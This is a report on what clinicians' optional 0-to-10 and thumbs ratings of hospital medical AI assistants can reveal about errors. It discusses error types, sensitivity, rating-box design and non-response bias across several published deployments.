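# What clinicians' optional 0-to-10 ratings can and cannot show about errors in medical AI assistants

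## What an optional score is and what it is used for

Many hospitals now give clinicians a medical assistant, which is a tool that answers clinical questions or summarises patient records. These tools are built on large language models, software trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Most have a feature for rating each answer. An optional score is one such rating, usually from 0 to 10 in this report, which the user can give or skip. Scores cost almost nothing to collect and come from people using the tool on real patients, so hospitals and vendors use them for many purposes, including to support claims that the tool is accurate.

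An invented case shows why that is risky. A hospital doctor asks the assistant for the dose of an anticoagulant in a patient with failing kidneys. The assistant replies in seconds, in clear paragraphs with a link to a guideline, but gives the dose for a patient with healthy kidneys, which is twice what this patient should have. The doctor, who does not know the right dose, rates the answer 9 out of 10 because it was quick and easy to follow. The answer then counts as one of the tool's better ones in the hospital's log.

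### From question to logged score

A language model has no information of its own about a particular patient, so hospital assistants first fetch relevant text and add it to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how an assistant does this at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The software starts with fixed background: the date, the clinician's role, and the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations. It adds up to 20 signed notes and reports, with a limit of 50,000 characters, and can add up to ten recent documents from other care providers in the region. For a question about the medical literature, the model writes a search query, a search engine returns articles, and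 a second call to the model cuts the list to three. The model then writes its answer, which appears on screen beside links to the sources.

Other hospitals arrange this differently. At Stanford, Shah, Ambers and colleagues built ChatEHR, which loads the patient's record into the model's input for the period and data types the user selects (*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, 2026). *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes a tool at Duke whose model plans its own search through the record and attaches a citation to each claim.

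An error can enter at any of these steps. At Saint-Luc, one answer left out pathology results because the record interface had not indexed them correctly, so the model never received them. In other cases, the model receives the right document but misreads it, or writes something that no document supports. The user sees only the finished text and gives it one score.

The rating control appears with each response. Stanford's is a pair of thumbs icons, with a text field for describing the error after a thumbs-down. Scout has a scale from 1 to 5. Griot and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 10 with a menu of reasons and a comment box, although the pilot feedback they publish consists of thumbs. None of these is a 0-to-10 score. A thumbs-down is roughly equivalent to a score below some cut-off, and either one is a rejection, meaning a negative verdict on the answer for any reason. Thumbs data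 cannot show where the cut-off should be on an eleven-point scale.

The score goes into a log with details of the interaction. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) examines a system at an academic medical centre where each log entry holds the question, the user's profession and department, which of two models answered, and the length of the patient record. If the user clicked thumbs up or down, the entry also holds that rating and any comment. Fewer than 2% of the interactions had a rating. Since most entries are blank, a database for a 0-to-10 scale has to keep blanks separate from zeros, so that a missing rating isn't counted as the lowest one. The entry should also record the model version, as at Saint-Luc, where staff can trace each response to the model that produced it. Otherwise, an average may mix the scores of two different tools.

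No field in such an entry records whether the answer was right.

### Satisfaction, acceptance and accuracy

A score measures satisfaction, which is how well the user thinks the answer served them. People also take it as a measure of acceptance or accuracy, but they have to infer these from the score or measure them separately. Acceptance is whether the clinician used the answer in their work, for instance by pasting it into a note or prescribing the dose it gave. Accuracy is whether the answer agrees with the evidence and the patient's record, as independent reviewers judge it.

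Satisfaction has several components. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated written answers to medical questions on eight statements, one about reliability and the others about relevance, new information, clarity, professional writing, time saved, expectations and length. A single 0-to-10 score combines all of these in unknown proportions.

Satisfaction and accuracy can differ, as some of the 47 ratings from the Saint-Luc pilot, which Griot and colleagues print in full, show. One physician gave a thumbs-up but commented that the answer had failed to transcribe the surgical protocol in a letter. Another gave a thumbs-up and chose "accurate information" from the menu, but explained why the advice on osteoporosis did not apply to a patient taking tamoxifen. Both saw the fault and approved the answer anyway, which is a different problem from the invented doctor's. In the Scout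 trial, by contrast, participants thought they had performed slightly worse with the tool, but blinded graders found their work no less accurate.

Satisfaction with an answer can differ from acceptance of it. In the same pilot, a physician gave a thumbs-down to an answer about bleeding risk despite agreeing with its conclusion that the patient needed anticoagulation and close monitoring. The physician's comment corrected the risk score item by item. Positive feedback, in turn, may not lead to action. At Stanford, an automated tool flags patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and 81% of clinicians' feedback on the flags was positive, yet only 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed were then referred for inpatient hospice. Referral depends on much besides a correct flag, so the 20% doesn't count against the tool.

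If the invented doctor prescribes the dose, that is false reliance, which means accepting wrong advice from the tool. It is also more common than one might expect for clinicians not to accept an accurate answer. Trip Database's *Learning from user feedback* (2026) reviews ratings of AskTrip, an assistant that answers clinical questions from published research. A frequent complaint was that an answer had drifted from a specific question into a general discussion of the topic. The information was not wrong, but it did not help with the decision.

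Unell and colleagues call a thumbs-up an "acceptance", which can mislead because a click does not show that anyone used the answer. They treat a rejection as a noisy sign of low perceived usefulness and note that correct answers can be rejected. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 rated answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians want more specific detail, but the ratings are also consistent with physicians asking harder questions or catching errors that the nurse practitioners missed.

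Two scores can use the same scale and still not be comparable. In the Scout trial, senior physicians graded completed tasks from 0 to 10 against a rubric that defines each number. An accuracy grade of 8 means no clinically significant errors, and a 7 means an error of moderate clinical relevance. The graders had chosen the patients' charts themselves and knew what a good answer should contain. Their 8 is therefore a finding about accuracy, unlike an 8 that a user gives between two patients without a rubric.

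### The errors an answer can contain

The most detailed published scheme comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write 450 clinical notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The scheme divides errors into hallucinations, meaning text that the source does not support, and omissions, meaning relevant facts that the note leaves out. Hallucinations come in four kinds:

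- fabrication, where the model produces information that is not in the source
- negation, where the output denies a clinically relevant fact
- causality, where the model supplies a cause that the source does not state
- contextual error, where the model mixes unrelated topics

The scheme sorts omissions into those about the current problem, the patient's history and medications, and the explanation and plan. An error of either type is major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or management. This report defines a clinically significant error similarly, as a false statement or an omission that could change a patient's care for the worse.

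The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and marked 84 of them as major. They found 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and marked 286 of them as major. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely to be major than an omission (44% against 16.7%). But the 450 notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, and omissions are harder for a reader to notice. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product. They tested a single model that is now old, so their error categories will stay useful longer than their rates.

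A scheme for consultation notes needs more categories before it fits an assistant that answers questions. It has no separate category for a wrong number, which is the only error in the dose case. Shah and colleagues provide one by separating hallucinations, which the record does not support, from inaccuracies, which contradict it. Their automated check found 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Those figures may be too high, because when Gao and colleagues ran a similar check on Scout and reviewed 17 flagged claims by hand, they found that the patient's chart supported 11 of them. The scheme also needs separate categories for outdated information and weak citations.

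| Kind of error | Published example | What the user must do to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A procedure that the record does not mention (Shah and colleagues) | Search the whole record |
| Wrong number or patient detail | A laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5 (Shah and colleagues) | Look up the original value |
| Omission | A cardiology summary without the patient's pacemaker and earlier stents (Unell and colleagues) | Already know what belongs there |
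| Outdated information | An old finding that newer notes contradict (Gao and colleagues) | Read the later documents |
| Unsupported citation | A polished, referenced answer resting on thin or indirect evidence (Trip Database) | Open the cited study |

Each check in the last column takes time that the assistant was supposed to save. A user who skips the check can still leave a score.

Reviewers also have to decide whether an answer should agree with the notes or with what they know about the patient. One answer included a statement that the team was considering palliative care, which appeared nowhere in the notes. A Saint-Luc physician reported the statement as a hallucination but added that it was true.

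### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

Someone who watches for low scores is using them as a diagnostic test for clinically significant errors. Every answer the assistant gives falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it contains such an error and whether it received a low score.

| | Answer contains a clinically significant error | Answer contains no such error |
|---|---|---|
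| **Score below the cut-off** | A: error caught | B: false alarm |
| **Score at or above the cut-off, or no score** | C: error missed | D: rightly left alone |

Sensitivity is the share of all errors that the signal flags, A / (A + C). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that contain an error, A / (A + B). The wrong dose that received a 9 out of 10 belongs in cell C, and so does every wrong answer that nobody rated. Leaving the unrated answers out of the table would make sensitivity look much higher than it is.

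Positive predictive value takes less work to estimate than sensitivity, because experts need to check only the answers that users flagged. Sensitivity depends on the errors in cell C, and finding those requires an audit, which is an independent expert review of answers that the reviewers choose by their own plan, including answers with high scores and answers with no score.

Unell and colleagues publish a complete table of this kind, but for users' rejections rather than errors. They trained a program to predict which questions would end in a thumbs-down. At one setting, it flagged 263 of 427 rated questions. Users had rejected 138 of those, and the program missed 30 other rejections, so its sensitivity was 138/168, or 82%, and its positive predictive value was 138/263, or 52%. At a stricter setting, it flagged only 25 questions, 22 of them correctly, which raised the positive predictive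 value to 88% but cut the sensitivity to 13%. Because the table counts rejections, the results at either setting don't show how many wrong answers the program would find. A vendor who quotes a sensitivity should be able to say which condition it refers to.

### Four jobs for one number

Hospitals and vendors use scores to demonstrate quality, detect errors, decide what to fix and train models. Because these uses have different requirements, a set of scores that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

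Proving quality is the most demanding use of optional scores, because the rated answers would have to resemble the unrated ones and the scores would have to follow accuracy. Shah and colleagues say they analyse thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to obtain "task specific error rates", and report 72.6% positive feedback for summaries of a patient's history and 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge. These are approval rates among the users who chose to click. The Stanford team evidently does not rely on these rates alone, since it counts unsupported claims separately.

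A score used as an alarm must be sensitive to errors, and someone must respond to it. At Saint-Luc, the project team triages reported incidents as they come in, reviews them at monthly meetings, and prioritizes faulty clinical reasoning and failed retrieval. The average score hardly matters for this work, because one low score with a comment identifying the wrong drug is more useful than a hundred scores of 8.

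A team looking for things to fix can tolerate missed errors if the complaints it receives are informative, and the comment usually helps more than the number. Trip Database reports that around 15% of several hundred pieces of feedback were low ratings, which it values most because it can act on them. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that sorted 107 feedback entries into five themes and rewrote a prompt to distinguish patient, clinician and family speakers. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December. These are shares of the feedback, not of the answers, so a rise in praise would also have lowered them.

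Scores can serve as training data for other software. Unell and colleagues trained a predictor on a few hundred rated questions to estimate the risk of a thumbs-down before the assistant had written anything. Given one rejected and one accepted question, it ranked the rejected one as riskier about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers can also use scores as a reward signal, the number that training pushes a model to increase. Either way, the software learns from mistaken scores too, so the wrong dose that was rated 9 becomes an example of a good answer.

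## Choosing the question and the scale

The doctor who rated the wrong dose 9 answered honestly, but the form had only one box. A better form could have recorded that nobody had checked the dose, although it would not have supplied the right one. It could also have let the next reader, perhaps a pharmacist, report the error and still rate the answer as quick and clear.

### Five ways to ask

Hospitals have five common ways to ask for feedback on an answer, and many combine two or three of them.

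| Instrument | What it records | What it costs the user | Errors it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-to-10 score | Strength of a general impression | One click and a choice among eleven numbers | Any error the user marked the answer down for, without naming it |
| Thumbs up or down | Direction of a general impression | One click | The same, with no hint of severity |
| Five-point agreement scale | Agreement with a statement, such as "this saved me time" | Reading each statement, then one click | Only errors that a statement asks about |
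| Tick-box error report | Type of fault, from a fixed list | One or two clicks after finding the fault | Errors that fit a type on the list |
| Free text | Whatever the user writes | Seconds to minutes of typing | Any error, sometimes with the correct value |

None of them can reveal an error that the user did not notice.

Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a 0-to-10 score can show degree. *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (2024) explains that this matters to physicians who review answers because a yes-or-no item on incorrect content cannot separate a minor slip from a response "rife with errors". Its rubric therefore uses five points with verbal labels, and the top point on one scale is "zero medical errors". However, those reviewers had set aside time to look for errors. When a user between two patients chooses between a 7 and an 8, the extra detail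 mostly reflects how pleased that user was with the answer.

Chat software often comes with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Saint-Luc's interface is a simplified version of Open WebUI, an open-source chat program. According to *Evaluation*, Open WebUI's guide to its rating feature, these ratings feed a leaderboard of models, and a rating changes the ranking only if a different model has also answered the same question. The leaderboard helps an administrator choose between two models, but it does little to help a hospital find wrong answers from the one model it runs.

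Agreement scales are more specific, but they cover only the statements that someone thought to include. In *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, 93 clinicians answered a survey about a tool that drafts explanations of test results for patients. Most found it easy to use (85%) and said it gave higher-quality explanations (72%). The negative free-text comments were about accuracy and completeness. People also tend to agree with the statements in a survey, which researchers call acquiescence.

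Tick-box reports label the fault, but the label is often vague. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, describe ten German chatbots for people with rheumatic diseases. Users who disliked an answer could choose a main reason from a list that included factual inaccuracy and unsafe content. For 125 of 190 dislikes, the reason was "insufficient", which doesn't identify what was missing. These users were patients, but clinicians' ticks are also hard to count. In the Saint-Luc pilot, clinicians labelled one complaint about a missing family doctor "factual error" and another, which supplied the family doctor's name, "omission". They labelled a third complaint, which read "incomplete information", as "other". A monthly chart of error types built from such ticks would partly reflect how people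 interpreted the categories.

Free-text comments can identify the fault behind a low score. One of the German users wrote, "I would also have expected the paranasal sinuses", which a developer can act on. Comments can also separate faults that would produce the same low score. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, 18 of the 107 feedback entries were about the level of detail, and they covered both notes that were nearly verbatim and notes that were too compressed. A team that saw only low scores would not know whether to ask the model for more detail or less. But clinicians often leave no comment. In the Saint-Luc pilot, only 18 of the 47 ratings came with one, and 13 of those 18 were on thumbs-downs.

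### What a bare number leaves open

Without labels on the scale, doctors may disagree about whether a 6 means they were satisfied. Survey methodologists usually advise labeling the points and expecting little extra precision from more than about seven of them. Teams that run medical assistants do not seem to have tested this advice by giving the same users two scales.

Reviewers' scoring habits can affect scores far more than differences between answers do, even when the reviewers have instructions. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) reports that when three clinicians scored 150 answers from a maternal-health assistant against prepared keys, one was stricter than the other two. For completeness, the mean squares, which measure how much of the variation in scores is due to each source, were 87.56 for reviewers and 0.55 for questions. For safety, they were 11.63 and 0.20. The average of such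 scores could easily change because a different person did the scoring.

*Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* reports a similar problem among 16 primary care physicians who rated draft replies to patients. For drafts with two or more raters, the intraclass correlation was 0.11 for the quality of the information and 0.012 for whether the draft was usable. This correlation is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when one rater's score is almost no help in predicting another's.

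In live use, the heaviest users' rating habits may affect the overall scores most. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, followed Scout, the Duke record-search tool, through 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users. The heaviest fifth of users accounted for 59% of the tasks. If everyone rated the same share of their answers, that fifth would also supply 59% of the scores. An analyst can limit their influence by averaging each user's scores before averaging across users, or by checking whether a score is low for the user who gave it.

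A single rating also combines speed, style and accuracy. Scout's median response time was 39.9 seconds, but a tenth of responses took longer than 153 seconds, so two equally accurate answers could receive different scores because one took four times as long. In *The Daily Dose* (2026), which evaluates an automated summary for radiation oncology staff, satisfaction was highest among people who thought they had saved more than five minutes and lowest among those who reported saving no time. Good summaries may save more time, so speed may not fully explain the difference, and a hospital couldn't tell from the satisfaction score whether it reflected the time saved or the quality of the summaries.

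Ratings sometimes reflect the rater's circumstances rather than the tool. *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid Following the Ottawa Decision Guide* (2025) describes a tool that helps cancer patients prepare for appointments. Its satisfaction item asked participants whether they agreed that using the system was frustrating, and they explained that it was their illness that frustrated them. A clinician's 3 at the end of a bad night shift could similarly reflect the shift.

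High scores often come without a reason. In the Saint-Luc pilot, 14 of the 25 thumbs-ups had neither a reason nor a comment, compared with 3 of the 22 thumbs-downs. Someone reading the log therefore learns less about the answers the hospital would most like to cite as successes.

Ratings can also show a ceiling effect, which occurs when so many scores sit at the top of a scale that nobody can tell good answers from very good ones. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) reports users' ratings of a chatbot for care around surgery, apparently out of 5. The averages were 4.32 for ease of understanding, 4.46 for explainability, 4.70 for safety and 4.75 for objectivity. Even if the developers made the chatbot much safer, its safety rating could rise by only 0.3. The high averages could mean that the chatbot was good in all four respects, or that people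 who like a tool tend to rate all its qualities highly.

### One zero among many tens

Averaging ratings can give one dangerous dose the same weight as ten mild complaints about length. Suppose 100 users score an assistant's answers. If 99 give a 10 and one, who has spotted a dangerous dose, gives a 0, the average is 9.9. If 90 give a 10 and ten give a 9 because the answers were a little long, the average is also 9.9.

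One 0 among *n* scores, with all the others at 10, lowers the average by 10/*n*, which is 0.1 of a point with 100 scores and 0.01 with 1,000. A dangerous answer therefore has less effect on the average as an assistant collects more scores, although the danger to the patient is the same. The median is even less useful for detecting such an answer, because it stays at 10 in both cases.

*Offline-First Quantized AI* avoids the problem by applying a critical-error rule to each response, regardless of its group's average. A hospital can similarly report how many answers received each rating from 0 to 10 and how many received none, and have someone read every answer with a very low score. The report can also include an average, as long as nobody uses it to decide whether the tool is safe.

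### Deployments with ten or eleven points

No published deployment appears to have given clinicians the option of rating each answer from 0 to 10. Three come close, but none compares its scores with audited accuracy.

Saint-Luc's 1-to-10 score is the closest to a 0-to-10 rating. Users rated 47 of 815 eligible answers in the pilot, and under 1% of answers once the whole hospital had access. Griot and colleagues report the ratings only as positive or negative, so readers cannot tell how doctors used the ten points, which scores counted as positive, or whether answers rated 2 had worse errors than answers rated 4. They also did not audit the answers, because they had set out to study adoption.

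Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, used 0-to-10 items in a survey at the end of a week-long trial. For seven days in July 2025, 22 radiologists at University Hospital Bonn, 17 of them residents, could use ten ready-made prompts for jobs such as translating a report or drafting its conclusion. The model, DeepSeek-R1, ran on the hospital's own server. In the survey, the radiologists scored each job they had tried. The quality scale had labels at its two ends, "unusable" at 0 and "excellent / perfect" at 10. Other questions covered the tool's potential, the editing needed and the minutes saved. The radiologists also reported whether critical errors, meaning ones that could harm a patient if nobody corrected them, had occurred never, once or several times.

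That separate item was worth having. Four of the ten jobs had the same median quality score, 8:

| Job | Median quality (0–10) | Users who reported a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring CT reports | 8.0 | 1 of 5 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 8.0 | 1 of 9 |
| Writing follow-up reports | 8.0 | 0 of 7 |
| Simplifying reports for patients | 8.0 | 0 of 7 |

With so few users, the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. But anyone who saw only the quality scores would have had no reason to look at CT structuring before patient reports. The scores still gave some information, since drafting conclusions had both the lowest median quality (6) and the most users who reported a critical error (3 of 16). Asking about speed separately also helped, because a single overall score would have hidden the gap between the medians for speed (7) and stability (10).

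Each Bonn rating records a user's impression of one type of task over a week. Because no rating is tied to a particular answer, nobody can go back and check whether the answers behind an 8 were right. Nowak and colleagues list the reliance on user-reported errors, without blinded expert review, among the study's limitations.

The third case is DR. INFO, an assistant that answers clinical questions from medical literature without access to patient records. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, enrolled 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal, who were to use it on five working days. A daily form asked on a five-point scale whether the tool had saved time and whether it had improved clinical decisions. The averages were 4.27 and 4.16, and ten participants completed the form on all five days. (Doubling 4.27 to get a score out of 10 would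 be wrong, because the scale starts at 1. The equivalent position on a 0-to-10 scale is 8.2, and even that assumes people use both scales in the same way.)

Corga da Silva and colleagues say that their five-point scales may have produced ceiling effects and recommend wider scales in future. Responses to their final form suggest that a wider scale may not be enough. The form asked how likely participants were to recommend the tool, from 0 to 10, and 13 of the 16 people who answered chose 9 or 10. None chose a number below 7. However, this question differed from those on the five-point scales, and the people who stayed to the end may have been the most enthusiastic. When the same form asked what they liked least, eight of the 16 mentioned slowness and six said that answers were too general or superficial.

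Corga da Silva and colleagues summarised the recommendation scores as a Net Promoter Score of 81. This marketing measure subtracts the percentage of people who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. Because 13 participants had not answered, the team recalculated the score under different assumptions. It would have been 45 (13/29) if all 13 had given a 7 or 8, and zero if all had given 6 or less. The measure also counts a 0 the same as a 6, which makes it even less suitable than an average for noticing a dangerous answer.

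All of the study's authors work for the company that makes DR. INFO, but they openly acknowledge the study's most important limitation, that nobody independently checked whether the answers were correct. They write that physician satisfaction is not evidence of correctness. They also cite a good result on HealthBench, a set of test conversations, but note that it can't replace checking the answers participants received.

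### Redesigning the rating box

Studies in which experts grade answers often keep quality and danger apart. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, radiation oncologists chose one of five labelled points from "very bad" to "very good" and then marked, as a separate step, whether the answer could be harmful in clinical decisions. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) describes clinicians grading diabetes advice on six qualities, with a separate safety flag for no concern, a minor concern that needs revision, or a major concern. Nobody on a ward will fill in six scales after each question. The separation itself, however, takes very little space:

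| Part of the box | Wording | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How well did this answer serve you? | 0 to 10, with "no use" at 0, "partly useful" at 5 and "just what I needed" at 10 |
| Check | Did you check the facts? | I did not check / I checked and found no error / I found an error |
| Harm | Report possible harm | One button, visible whether or not the user gives a score |

The satisfaction item keeps the familiar 0-to-10 rating and is clearly presented as a measure of satisfaction. Its labels do not mention accuracy because users who have not checked an answer cannot judge whether it is accurate.

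In the invented case, the doctor gives a 9 and clicks "I did not check". Later, a pharmacist checks the dose in the same answer and finds that it is wrong. The pharmacist still thinks the answer was fast and clear, so gives it an 8, but also clicks "I found an error" and presses the harm button. The old box would have recorded only an average of 8.5. The new one also records that the doctor approved the answer without checking it and that the pharmacist filed a report, which someone needs to read that day.

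The check question also affects what a hospital can conclude from a batch of high scores. Suppose an assistant receives 200 scores of 9 or 10 in a month, and 30 of those users say they checked the answer and found no error. The other 170 scores are evidence that people liked the answers. The 30 are weak evidence of accuracy, because a user can check the wrong document or miss an omission, but a hospital that quotes them knows they came from users who said they had checked.

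A menu of error types can follow "I found an error". In *Publicly Accessible Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions About Spondylodiscitis*, spine surgeons used a short menu to say why an answer fell short: off topic, clear mistakes, too much information, too little information, or other. They gave a reason only if they were dissatisfied. That condition would be a mistake in a live tool, since two of the Saint-Luc thumbs-ups came with descriptions of faults. The check question and the harm button have to be available even to people who give a 10.

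Extra questions may reduce response. Griot and colleagues believe that each added click does so, and their pilot is consistent with that, since only 26 of the 47 ratings included a reason and 18 included a comment. These figures show that people stopped partway, but they cannot show how many would have rated if the form had been shorter or longer. Much of the loss can be avoided if the software saves each click immediately, so that a rating is kept even when the user leaves the remaining questions blank. The sight of a longer box may still deter some people from rating at all. That is probably acceptable, because a hospital can more easily do without some satisfaction scores than a single report of a wrong dose. If the box has to be shortened, the harm button should be the last part removed.

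### Timing, names and required ratings

Right after an answer appears, the user knows how fast and clear it was but may not yet know whether it was right. They may discover an error hours later, when a laboratory result arrives or a colleague calls. The Bonn survey waited a week, and by then nobody could match the scores to the answers. It is better to ask about satisfaction straight away and keep the box open so that users can report errors later. Each Scout task already has its own log entry with one user, one patient record and one response, so a late report can be attached to the right answer. The log should keep the original score beside the later correction, because the time between them shows how long the error went unnoticed.

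Deciding whether to collect names is harder. A resident may not want to click "I did not check" on a form that a department head can read. The Bonn survey asked for an email address, although the hospital's works council, which represents staff, had approved the system on condition that nobody collected usage statistics to monitor employees. If reports are fully anonymous, though, nobody can ask the reporter what was wrong, and analysts cannot adjust for strict and lenient scorers. Corga da Silva and colleagues had to match names by hand when 29 participants appeared under 31 names, and they left four anonymous entries out of their analysis of individuals. They recommend giving each person a unique identifier from the start. A random code would work, with one safety officer able to look up who filed a harm report and departments seeing only totals.

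Open WebUI saves a snapshot of the whole conversation whenever someone rates a response, and in a hospital that conversation may describe a patient. Bonn's data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days. A hospital with such a rule has to decide in advance whether the rule covers rated conversations, or the answer behind a complaint may be deleted before anyone reviews it.

An optional rating box collects ratings only from people who choose to use it. A hospital could instead require a rating on a few answers, which the software would pick at random before the model writes them, so that nothing about an answer affects whether it is picked. Requiring ratings on one in 50 of Scout's 80,465 tasks would have produced about 1,600 ratings over 11 months. At an assumed 20 seconds each, they would have taken only about nine hours of staff time in total, spread across more than 2,600 people.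 Expert review of random answers costs far more per answer, but it measures accuracy, which a required rating does not.

When a rating is required, a hurried doctor may click 10 just to make the box disappear. An "I can't judge" option gives that doctor an honest alternative, and the software can record how quickly people clicked so that an analyst can check whether instant 10s are distorting the result. The required scores also need their own column in the log, because their one advantage over the optional scores is that users did not choose which answers to rate, and mixing the two would lose it.

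## Who leaves a score and who does not

Only a few users leave optional scores. If those users differ from the rest, the average score will differ from what it would have been if every answer had been rated. This difference is called non-response bias, and it can be larger than any improvement a hospital hopes to see in its scores.

### How few answers receive a rating

Unell and colleagues give the fullest account of who rates a medical assistant. Between 1 September 2025 and 11 April 2026, staff at the academic medical centre had 74,729 interactions with the tool and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 1,196 of them, or 1.6%. The team analysed 878 of these ratings. It kept only the first question of each conversation, which removed 211 ratings, and then dropped 96 with missing details and 11 from staff deliberately trying to make the system fail. Keeping only first questions may matter because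 it excludes ratings from users who got a poor answer, rephrased the question and clicked thumbs-down on the second attempt.

Users rejected a third of the 878 answers. The share was roughly 27% before the last 19 weeks and 39% (168 of 427) during them, so any rejection rate quoted from this system should include the dates it covers.

At Saint-Luc, the rating rate fell from 5.8% in the one-month pilot to under 1% over the next five months. In those five months, 1,028 physicians, nurses and students held 14,910 conversations and left 190 ratings. Griot and colleagues attribute the pilot's higher rate to enthusiastic volunteers and to the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being studied. A hospital that plans its monitoring around a pilot's rating rate may get about a sixth of the ratings it expected. The share of positive ratings changed little,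 from 53% to 47%, and chance could easily explain the difference because the pilot had only 47 ratings.

A percentage without a count is even harder to use. A poster from UCM, the University of Chicago's medical centre, reports that 83% of the thumbs feedback on its staff chatbot, ChatUCM, was positive. It gives the number of users (over 750) and queries (over 4,000) since June 2025, but not the number of ratings. If staff rated 1.6% of queries, the 83% would be based on about 64 ratings, but five positive ratings out of six would also give 83%. The query count also covers a different period, because the percentage includes only feedback given after a model upgrade on 29 July.

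| Deployment | Who could rate | Answers rated | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic medical centre (Unell and colleagues) | Clinical and administrative staff | 1,196 of 74,729 (1.6%) | 67% of the 878 analysed |
| Saint-Luc, pilot | 28 senior physicians | 47 of 815 (5.8%) | 53% |
| Saint-Luc, whole hospital | Physicians, nurses, students | 190 (under 1%) | 47% |
| ChatUCM | Hospital staff and administrators | Not published | 83% |
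| German rheumatology chatbots | Patients | 2,671 of 6,291 (42.5%) | 93% |

All five rows count thumbs or likes. A 0-to-10 scale would probably have a lower rating rate, since choosing among eleven numbers takes a little more thought.

The German chatbots have by far the highest rating rate of the five. Their users were patients, who weren't rating answers in the middle of a shift. They had also heard about the chatbots from their rheumatologists or from patient organisations, and they knew that researchers would use the data. Any of these differences could explain the rate. Wilhelmi and colleagues also found that users rated a larger share of answers in longer sessions. Patients who left after one answer were therefore less likely to rate what they read than patients who kept asking questions, and people may well keep asking because they like the answers.

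Clinicians can have high rating rates too. *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports ratings for 739 of 769 AI-drafted summaries in an eye clinic, or 96%. If the clinic expected clinicians to rate every summary, that would explain the rate. Clinicians called a quarter of the summaries "disturbing", the lowest category. The study also shows how easily missing ratings can be counted in an average. Its scale ran from –1 to 3, and its published mean of 1.08 can be reproduced only by counting the 30 unrated summaries as zeros. Leaving them out gives 1.12. This error makes little difference when 4% of ratings are missing, but when 98% are missing it would pull almost any average close to zero.

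### Differences between roles

Unell and colleagues compared the questions that received a rating with all the questions in the log. The two sets were roughly alike, with some clear exceptions. Residents used the tool often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated a much larger share of their answers. Primary care departments and inpatient units also rated more than others did. Rejection rates varied as well:

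| Role | Ratings analysed | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Patient flow coordinator | 48 | 69% |
| Resident | 21 | 38% |
| Physician | 346 | 33% |
| Registered nurse | 189 | 32% |
| Nurse practitioner | 142 | 17% |

In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40, a much larger difference than any in this table. Unell and colleagues write that physicians reject more than average, but in their counts the physicians' rejection rate is almost exactly the average of 33%. The cardiology pattern therefore does not hold for physicians in general.

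Part of the explanation may be that the groups use the tool for different tasks. One of the cardiology physicians asked for a one-line description of a patient with that day's objective data and a plan. A nurse practitioner asked for relevant updates since the last clinic visit. A missing pacemaker would be obvious in the one-line description, but a summary of updates can omit something without looking incomplete. The same model could be equally accurate on both tasks and still make errors that are easier to notice in the one-line description.

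Usage logs from Duke support the idea that clinicians' tasks differ by role. Yeh and colleagues sorted Scout prompts by the operation requested. Attending physicians mostly wanted a summary or synthesis (50.6% of their tasks). Registered nurses most often wanted an evaluation (43.4%), a category that includes risk scores and eligibility checks. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, grouped together in the study, had the largest share of drafting. However, the association between role and task was modest, with a Cramér's V of 0.15 to 0.18, where 0 means no association and 1 a complete one. The nurses may also not be typical, because they came to Scout through the trial and early access.

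The model is another possible cause. At the academic medical centre, users rejected 47% of rated answers from GPT-4o-mini and 26% of those from GPT-4.1-mini. If cardiology physicians got the weaker model more often, that would explain some of the gap. Unell and colleagues do not report how many people left the ratings, so the 40 from nurse practitioners could come from a few people who liked the tool. There may still be a real difference in quality, but to find it, reviewers would have to grade answers to the same kind of question from both groups.

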